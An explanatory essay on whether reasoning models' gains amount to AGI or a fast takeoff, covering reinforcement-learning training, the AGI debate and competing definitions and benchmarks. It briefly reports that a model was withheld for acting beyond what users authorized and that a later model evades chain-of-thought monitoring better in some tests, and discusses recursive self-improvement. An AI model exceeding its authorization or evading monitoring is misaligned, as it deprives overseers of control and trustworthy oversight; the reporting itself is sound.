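# Do the Capability Gains of Reasoning Models Indicate AGI or the Start of a Fast Takeoff?

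## Reasoning models, AGI and takeoff: the terms and the three claims

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models have since succeeded on one hard test after another in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles, and each jump has revived a dispute about what these gains mean. Some observers conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth and level of cognitive ability, has arrived or nearly arrived. Some conclude that a fast takeoff has begun, in which AI would go from about human level to far beyond it within about a year. Some conclude, with or without accepting the other two claims, that AI has become more likely to cause a catastrophe.

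### How developers train and run reasoning models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train them to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then trained the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 further on sample answers that people had written and on people's ratings of the chatbots' replies. These chatbots start answering immediately. The model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so a one-line reply to a hard problem gets little more computation than a one-line reply to an easy one.

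A reasoning model writes a long working text, the chain of thought, before it answers. Each step becomes input for the next, so the chain works as scratch paper and lets the model spend more computation on a harder problem. Users could already get a chatbot to write out its steps by asking. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which was new in how it was trained. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs and so makes similar ones more frequent. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through this training to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one failed.

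OpenAI did not publish the procedure. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working one in January 2025. Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described two models, and the simpler of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shows the mechanism most clearly. The researchers took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it on problems with checkable answers. According to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), the model produced 16 outputs for each question. A fixed rule then scored every output, by matching the final answer against a key or by running the code, with a further reward for the right format. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each output's reward *r* with the rewards of the other outputs in its group:

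*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then adjusts the network to make outputs with a positive *A* more probable and outputs with a negative *A* less probable. Suppose that 4 of the 16 outputs are right, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output has an *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The useful problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time. R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together during this training.

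R1-Zero's chains of reasoning were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers built the full DeepSeek-R1 in more stages, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. They began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Next, they used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, again with rule-based rewards, including one for keeping to a single language. They then had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, added material unrelated to reasoning, and trained on the resulting 800,000 or so examples. A last round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests and used neural networks that predict human preferences, because no simple rule can score whether a reply is helpful or harmless. OpenAI's training method may differ, but R1-Zero shows that checkable answers are enough to bring out long chains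 of reasoning, without human-written solutions to imitate beyond any in the base model's training text.

Developers can also raise a model's accuracy after training by using more computation to answer each question. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy against computation, both in training and at answer time, and it rose smoothly in both plots. But the computation axis was logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation by a roughly constant factor. Majority voting also stops helping after a point. The Stanford slides cite an older Google model, Minerva, whose score on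 a mathematics benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with majority voting but leveled off before 100 samples.

The dependence on checkable answers explains why the gains came first in mathematics and code. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily a solution can be verified. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Competition problems with answer keys and programming tasks with good test cases meet most of these conditions. Essays and proposed diets do not, because checking an essay's facts may take longer than writing it, and testing a diet might take years. OpenAI's first results fit this pattern, with human raters preferring an early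 o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks.

Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Part of his evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But researchers only use benchmarks that they can score easily and objectively, as Wei observes, so this evidence comes from the tasks on which this kind of training works best. He expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks than on others. If he is right, test scores will tend to overstate AI's general ability.

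### From o1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The larger claims began almost at once. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, compared the new method with the older practice of training ever larger models, and held that trading computation at answer time for better decisions "removes one of the last hard barriers to AGI." On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, its next reasoning model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who had designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure adaptation to unfamiliar tasks, reported that o3 had scored 75.7% where GPT-4o had managed 5%. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and added that he did not think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks. (The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one he had tested.)

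Chollet also guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging them, and that it depended on reasoning examples that human experts had labelled. According to the Alignment Forum post, o1 used no explicit search and had learned to search within its own chain of thought. DeepSeek's results a month later favoured the simpler account, at least as a sufficient explanation, because R1-Zero had neither a separate search procedure nor human-labelled chains. This matters to the dispute because a simple method is easier for other companies to copy and scale up.

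In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the argument over AGI resumed. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, describes reasoning models as the core of AI's capability gains over the past two years.

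OpenAI made the boldest claim on 3 September 2026, when it presented GPT-6 Astra as the likely onset of AGI, according to *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026). Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words Franzen used as his title. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI when the idea was unfashionable, was less impressed. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster.

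OpenAI then held back the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorized. The company also paused training of its most capable systems for a time, and resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists rival models released in the same fortnight: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic, Qwen4-Max from Alibaba, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon from Google. Users of Fable 5.2 cannot turn off its reasoning, a sign that the distinction between chatbots and reasoning models has faded.

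A newer model is not always more useful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he kept working mostly with an older Claude model. The pace of launches doesn't measure progress either. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, but the count includes light, cheap variants as well as flagships.

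### Takeoff and its speeds

The idea behind takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He expected this to start an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good gave no timetable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), sorted takeoffs by the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He chose these categories because they differ in how people could respond. Nobody has time to respond in a fast takeoff, while in a slow one people have time to build new institutions and make repeated attempts at a solution.

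Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for slow takeoff in 2018 that doesn't require agreement on what counts as human-level AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, near the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would be the fastest economic change in history, though with a few years' visible warning before growth was at its steepest.

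Recent writers more often measure takeoff from the point when AI systems can do all of AI research without human help. Good's loop could then run by itself as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. In this usage, a fast takeoff takes about a year or less. Many of these writers focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which automated research alone accelerates progress while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. That could happen inside a few companies before it showed up in economic statistics.

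The same takeoff can count as fast, moderate or slow, depending on the definition. Suppose that in January 2030 AI systems take over all AI research and roughly match people in general ability, and that by October they far surpass people. Those nine months would be a fast takeoff in the recent usage and a moderate one in Bostrom's. By Christiano's test, the takeoff would be slow if world output had doubled between 2026 and 2030.

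The claim that a fast takeoff "has begun" is therefore ambiguous. Strictly, it means that AI research has already been fully automated. Speakers often mean something weaker, that AI now speeds up AI research and will soon take it over, which is partly a forecast. OpenAI's risk categories distinguish between these stages. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's April 2025 version of the categories defined High as help comparable to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and reserved the next level, "Critical", for full automation.

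### Why the three claims need separate evidence

People often conflate the claims in everyday speech. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. In that usage, the arrival of AGI implies that a takeoff has already finished. Agüera y Arcas distinguishes generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Even if they were right, no takeoff followed in the next three years by any of the definitions above.

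A takeoff could also begin without AGI. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and comparing scores, which is close to the kind of work that Wei's conditions favour. Suppose a system could do all of it but could not learn an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does, or work in a physical workshop. Most definitions of AGI would exclude that system, but the takeoff would have begun. If it ran to its end, it would presumably produce AGI.

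A catastrophe could happen without AGI or a fast takeoff. A system that can find weaknesses in critical software or help someone make a pathogen adds to the danger, even if it can do nothing else. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, although Sol did not reach High for self-improvement.

Conversely, someone could accept that AGI has arrived, or even that a takeoff has begun, but argue that people can supervise these systems well enough to keep catastrophe from becoming more likely. When it introduced o1, OpenAI argued that a legible chain of thought would let people monitor a model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. Later evidence has weakened that hope. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. That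 finding supports the claim about catastrophe equally well whether or not Astra is AGI.

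## The case for calling current models AGI, and the case against

People who say AGI has arrived usually point to the many things current models do well. Their critics point to simple things the models still get wrong, or to abilities they lack, such as learning on the job. The two sides accept most of the same test results, so they are largely arguing about what general intelligence requires.

### Cowen, Brockman and Huang

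The economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released it. In *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and gave no definition of AGI. He came closer to an argument in a follow-up post, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), where he wrote that o3 beat people on a vast array of topics, although simple questions could still trick it. He didn't mind if others refused to call that AGI. He expected o3 to have little effect at first because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly.

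Cowen's claim is mostly about answering questions, and a model can answer them better than almost anyone and still do a colleague's other work poorly. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school quoted in Willison (2025), took a middle position. He said he didn't know whether o3 was AGI, but thought "Jagged AGI" a credible description. He meant a system superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that people often need an expert to find out where it fails.

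Greg Brockman closed his remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", but the rest of what he said was more hedged. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he once predicted, and Fortune (2026) reported that he saw the operation of computers as a possible start of the era. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted by M. G. Siegler). Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the "AGI era" as a historical claim, like dating the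 smartphone era from the first smartphone, and notes that such a claim is hard to falsify.

A few months earlier, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman had put OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He said that AGI would still be jagged but would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, which is a standard outsiders could check. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows. Even if some of the tasks are flawed or unusually hard, these scores are some way short of Brockman's standard.

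Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September 2026 that "AGI has arrived," without defining the term. He had said much the same in March to the podcaster Lex Fridman, but in answer to Fridman's unusual test of whether an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

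Huang had a large financial interest in the claim. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), and it made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Brockman's company sells the model. Without a definition, the public has only the two men's judgement to go on, and their interests are a reason to discount it, though they don't prove them wrong.

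Investors did not react as if AGI had transformed the economic outlook. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that real interest rates are a better gauge than share prices, which reflect too many things. His rule of thumb is that real rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. He cited work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. This is evidence that investors do not expect a boom, but only weak evidence against AGI, since Cowen had predicted that markets would hardly move.

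### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful case for AGI came from four professors at the University of California San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. *Nature* published their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, in February 2026. From the account that Erika Johnson wrote for their university, the argument can be set out like this:

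1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No person knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery. It requires breadth, which is ability in many domains (mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning, creative work), and depth, which is strong performance within them.
3. The best current models match individual people in breadth and depth.
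4. The usual objections to crediting models with general intelligence would disqualify people too.
5. So current models have general intelligence.

The professors support the claim that models match people by sorting the evidence into tiers. The lowest tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate San Diego experiment in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and his colleagues hold that leading models have reached both. They also describe a superhuman tier of revolutionary scientific discoveries, but do not require it because very few people would qualify.

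They answer the objections by pointing to people with the same limitation. Models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts, but people have false memories and cognitive biases. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. To the objection that models learn in an alien way, they reply that the human brain is only one possible design. The professors also reject standards that no individual person meets, such as perfect reliability and instant learning, and trace them to industry's interest in profit.

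Blaise Agüera y Arcas has a theory of why training on text might produce such breadth. Predicting the next word takes grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world, so he suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity. Musser points out that this isn't so in people, who can lose their language to brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. His theory would explain why people can ask a model for nearly anything, but not how often the answer will be good.

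The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as interchangeable. Many people use AGI to mean something more demanding than the ability of one person, as OpenAI does in its charter, so a reader could accept every premise in the *Nature* argument and still deny that AGI in this sense exists.

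### Marcus on unreliability and undefined claims

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has answered nearly every one of these claims. In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, he complained that Cowen had ignored existing definitions of AGI and never explained why o3 qualified when earlier models did not. He cited a test by Colin Fraser in which o3 added fairly large whole numbers correctly about 87% of the time. Ordinary software adds such numbers without error. Marcus attributes o3's mistakes to a general weakness of language models, which do well on questions close to their training data but often fail when a question differs subtly from it.

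He and two colleagues then replied to the *Nature* comment. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and his colleagues replaced this with success on tests. Their best evidence comes from a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement. Models tended to give a confident rating anyway, which would mislead anyone who relied on them when caution was most needed.

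Other parts of the reply are weaker. It compares language models to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they hadn't seen before, without being capable of abstract reasoning. But we know the limits of pigeons because they fail at other tasks. If models only approximate intelligence, they should also fail at some unfamiliar tasks, so the dispute is again about performance. The reply also cites two papers from 2023 for the claim that state-of-the-art systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but both papers predate reasoning models.

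When Astra came out, Marcus gave it more credit than he had given o3. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the puzzle games it was playing, an approach he had championed for nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust that ability was. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, as Wei's account of training also predicts. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he thought Astra still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI and said that announcing AGI without defining it muddied the debate.

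By November, Marcus had turned to money. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) argued that profits remained elusive and that studies showing poor returns for businesses confirmed his warnings about reliability. But poor returns are weak evidence about how general the models are. A company can lose money on a very capable employee if it pays too much or has no suitable work, and it can make a lot of money from a narrow machine.

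### Chollet, LeCun and Karpathy on missing abilities

François Chollet, as Bauschard explains his view, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. He therefore rejects the idea that a long list of skills amounts to intelligence. If a model learns to solve a type of puzzle from a million examples and a child learns from three, they have the same skill, but the child has shown far more intelligence. By this standard, the exam results in the *Nature* argument are the wrong kind of evidence, because they measure skills but not what it took to acquire them.

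When Chollet reported o3's results in December 2024, he proposed a test for AGI: it will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, was the best-known example of such tasks until Astra succeeded on it. Alberto reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that Chollet called the model a "step change". Chollet's own theory implies this, because Astra worked out the rules of new games from a small number of moves.

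ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, nevertheless denied that the result proved AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop sees invention as the main remaining gap, because Astra can pursue goals in an unfamiliar environment but there is no evidence yet that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes. The next version of the benchmark will focus on invention. It will be a fair continuation of Chollet's test if ordinary people find its tasks easy, but it will measure something different if the tasks require originality that few people have.

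Everyday examples of the gap remain. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Astra might do better, but neither success nor failure on one chore would settle Chollet's test.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, objects to the whole approach. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed that an intelligent system needs memory, the ability to plan, and a world model that predicts the consequences of possible actions. He has long argued that training models to predict text will not provide these. He has since co-founded a company to develop the alternative, so people on both sides of the debate have commercial interests. Astra's models of its games are at least a partial counterexample to his argument, since it used them to predict the effects of its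 moves, although a grid of coloured blocks is much easier to model than a kitchen or a negotiation.

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy gave a more practical list of what models lacked. He said that they couldn't use computers well, and that they couldn't learn continually because they didn't retain what a person told them. He guessed that fixing such problems would take about a decade. In 2026, R&D World quoted him as saying that leading models solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems." Since the interview, models have improved a good deal at using computers but less at learning on the job. Even Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which accepts the AGI label, concedes that Astra loses what it learns during a run when the run ends.

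How much the inability to learn counts against calling current models AGI depends on what the term means. In 1953 surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, and Chen and his colleagues could fairly argue that a model that forgets can have general intelligence too. But Molaison could not live independently, and no employer could have trained him for a new profession. If AGI means a system that can take over people's jobs, the inability to learn is a serious defect.

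### Whether expert performance implies generality

In people, expert performance is good evidence of wider ability. Someone who can solve PhD-level physics problems can almost certainly follow a film, pick up the routines of a new office and notice when a question makes no sense. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, so an employer can use an exam result to judge abilities well beyond those the exam tests.

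The same inference is much less safe for a model. Its training includes material close to many exams and rewards right answers to similar problems, so we would expect it to do well on exams whether or not it has broader ability. o3 gave expert answers in many fields but got about one in eight of Fraser's additions wrong, a combination that would be very strange in a person. This inference is the weak point of the *Nature* argument. Its claim that models match individual people has strong support in mathematics and science but much less in practical reasoning, for which there are few good tests.

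The critics also can't safely infer from failures on simple tasks that a model lacks general intelligence. Tasks look simple to us because we are good at them. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and Chen and his colleagues point out that people can't control eight limbs independently, as an octopus can. We don't conclude from these limits that human intelligence isn't general. A test made of tasks that people find easy will favour minds with a human pattern of strengths. Such a test is reasonable for finding out whether AI can replace people, but less reasonable for defining intelligence in general.

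Messy practical work, where nobody has decided in advance which problems will come up, would be a better test than either exams or trick questions. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin describes the experiments that come closest, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with such complex work, and he lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. If models get better at running a café without training on anything much like it, Chen and his colleagues are probably right that the ability is general, but if every new kind of work needs its own training, Marcus is closer to the truth.

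### The dispute over moving goalposts

Believers in AGI often complain that sceptics change the test whenever a model passes it. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, says this of Marcus, who replied within hours of Huang's post that it offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester answers that Marcus himself helped develop a definition, but then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI.

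The bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Marcus and Brundage describe the tasks as belonging to three levels of human ability:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
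| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify |

Forrester is right that the list as a whole is superhuman. A system that did all six tasks in the first two rows would still need two from the last row to reach eight, and hardly any person could do that. Roytburg's article presents the list as a description of a well-educated adult, which makes the requirement sound absurd. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system with fewer must lack it. The terms of the bet therefore don't support critics who cite the unfinished list as proof that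 AGI has not arrived.

The dates contradict the accusation that Marcus shifted his standard. He and Brundage signed the bet on 30 December 2024, twenty months before Astra, and the definition he supposedly abandoned for it dates from 2025. They took the tasks from lists Marcus had proposed in 2023 and 2024, then changed them in Brundage's favor by dropping physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, and later narrowing the requirement on mathematical proofs.

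Critics sometimes have good reason to change a test. When computers beat the best chess players with little more than fast search, researchers learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence, so it made sense to stop treating chess skill as a sign of it. A change should be judged by whether the critic said beforehand that passing the old test would not be enough, and whether ordinary people could pass the new one. Chollet does well on both counts so far. He said before o3 that passing ARC-AGI would not amount to AGI, and people can solve the games in ARC-AGI-3. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1910 could come up with general relativity. That is harder to defend as a test of human-level ability, because almost nobody except Einstein would pass.

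The standard can also be lowered. Forrester, which sells clients advice on preparing for AGI, published its criteria in August 2025, more than a year before it applied them to Astra. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But a system at its first stage, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, and Forrester says Astra has reached this stage. A system that did only this would not have general intelligence by the standards of Marcus or of the *Nature* comment.

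## How the main definitions of AGI classify current models

Widely used definitions of AGI differ on whom a system must match, on how many tasks, whether physical skills count, and whether the system must work unsupervised. As of autumn 2026, no published test shows that a current model meets any of the definitions below. Several of these definitions have no complete test, so it is often more accurate to say that a model has not been shown to meet a definition than to say that it doesn't meet it.

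### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." which can be read in several ways. "Humans" might mean average workers or the specialists an employer would otherwise hire. "Most" might refer to tasks, hours or wages. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, and whether it is counted can change the result. Suppose desk work earns 60% of all wages and a model outperforms humans at three quarters of it, measured by wages. The model then outperforms humans at 45% of all paid work, which falls short of "most." If only desk work counts, the same model meets the threshold with 75%.

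Current models don't clearly meet even the easier version. Astra's score of 41.4% on multi-step workflows is hard to reconcile with the claim that it outperforms people at most office work, and success on exams is weak evidence of autonomy. OpenAI has not formally declared that Astra qualifies, and Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch briefing, as Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Settling the question would require sampling jobs in proportion to their economic value and comparing unsupervised AI with the people who do them.

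### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines levels of AGI by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it performs that well. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of fluent writers of English.

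Four of the six principles behind the levels, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes, bear directly on the disputes over current models:

- Capabilities count, but the processes behind them don't. A model need not work like a brain, so LeCun's objection to text prediction matters only if it shows up in what models can do.
- The tasks are cognitive and metacognitive (planning, judging one's own work, learning new skills). No robot body is necessary.
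- Potential counts, not deployment. A model could qualify before any company had used it to replace a worker.
- The tasks should have ecological validity, meaning that they resemble things people value in real life. Exam results are therefore weak evidence.

A system's rating depends on how broad its abilities are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a Virtuoso but narrow system, and the general-purpose models of about 2024 as only Emerging AGI. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of the levels paper still rated models no higher than Emerging. He describes models as superhuman at reading and recalling text, and as experts at coding tasks of several hours and at scientific questions with known answers. These strengths don't qualify them as Competent AGI, which requires at least median performance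 on most tasks, including metacognitive ones.

The levels are too coarse to track recent progress, because the same label covers the chatbots of 2023 and the much stronger reasoning models that followed. Morris and colleagues also have not fixed a list of tasks, so nobody can calculate how far Astra is from the Competent level, and careful people could reasonably disagree about whether it is already there.

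DeepMind's next proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single label with a profile of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give the same private tests of each faculty, under the same conditions, to the system and a large sample of adults, then work out what percentage of the adults the system beats.

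The sample would represent all adults with at least a high-school education, which is an easier standard than the one used in the levels. A model that solves a statistics problem better than most high-school graduates but worse than most statisticians is above the median on the new scale but below Competent on the old one.

The framework cannot classify any model yet. The three profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) introduced a public Google contest to fill these gaps. The framework also sets no score at which a system becomes AGI. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even of a system that reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, because no human sample captures everything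 people can do.

### The Hendrycks score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition with the most detailed published scores. An AI is AGI under this definition if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over more than a century by finding which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built their ten domains from the rest.

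Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-5 scored 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning. It received full marks for deduction (2), planning (1) and understanding other people's beliefs (2), half marks for inferring rules from examples (2 of 4), and no marks for adapting to feedback (0 of 1).

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
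|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

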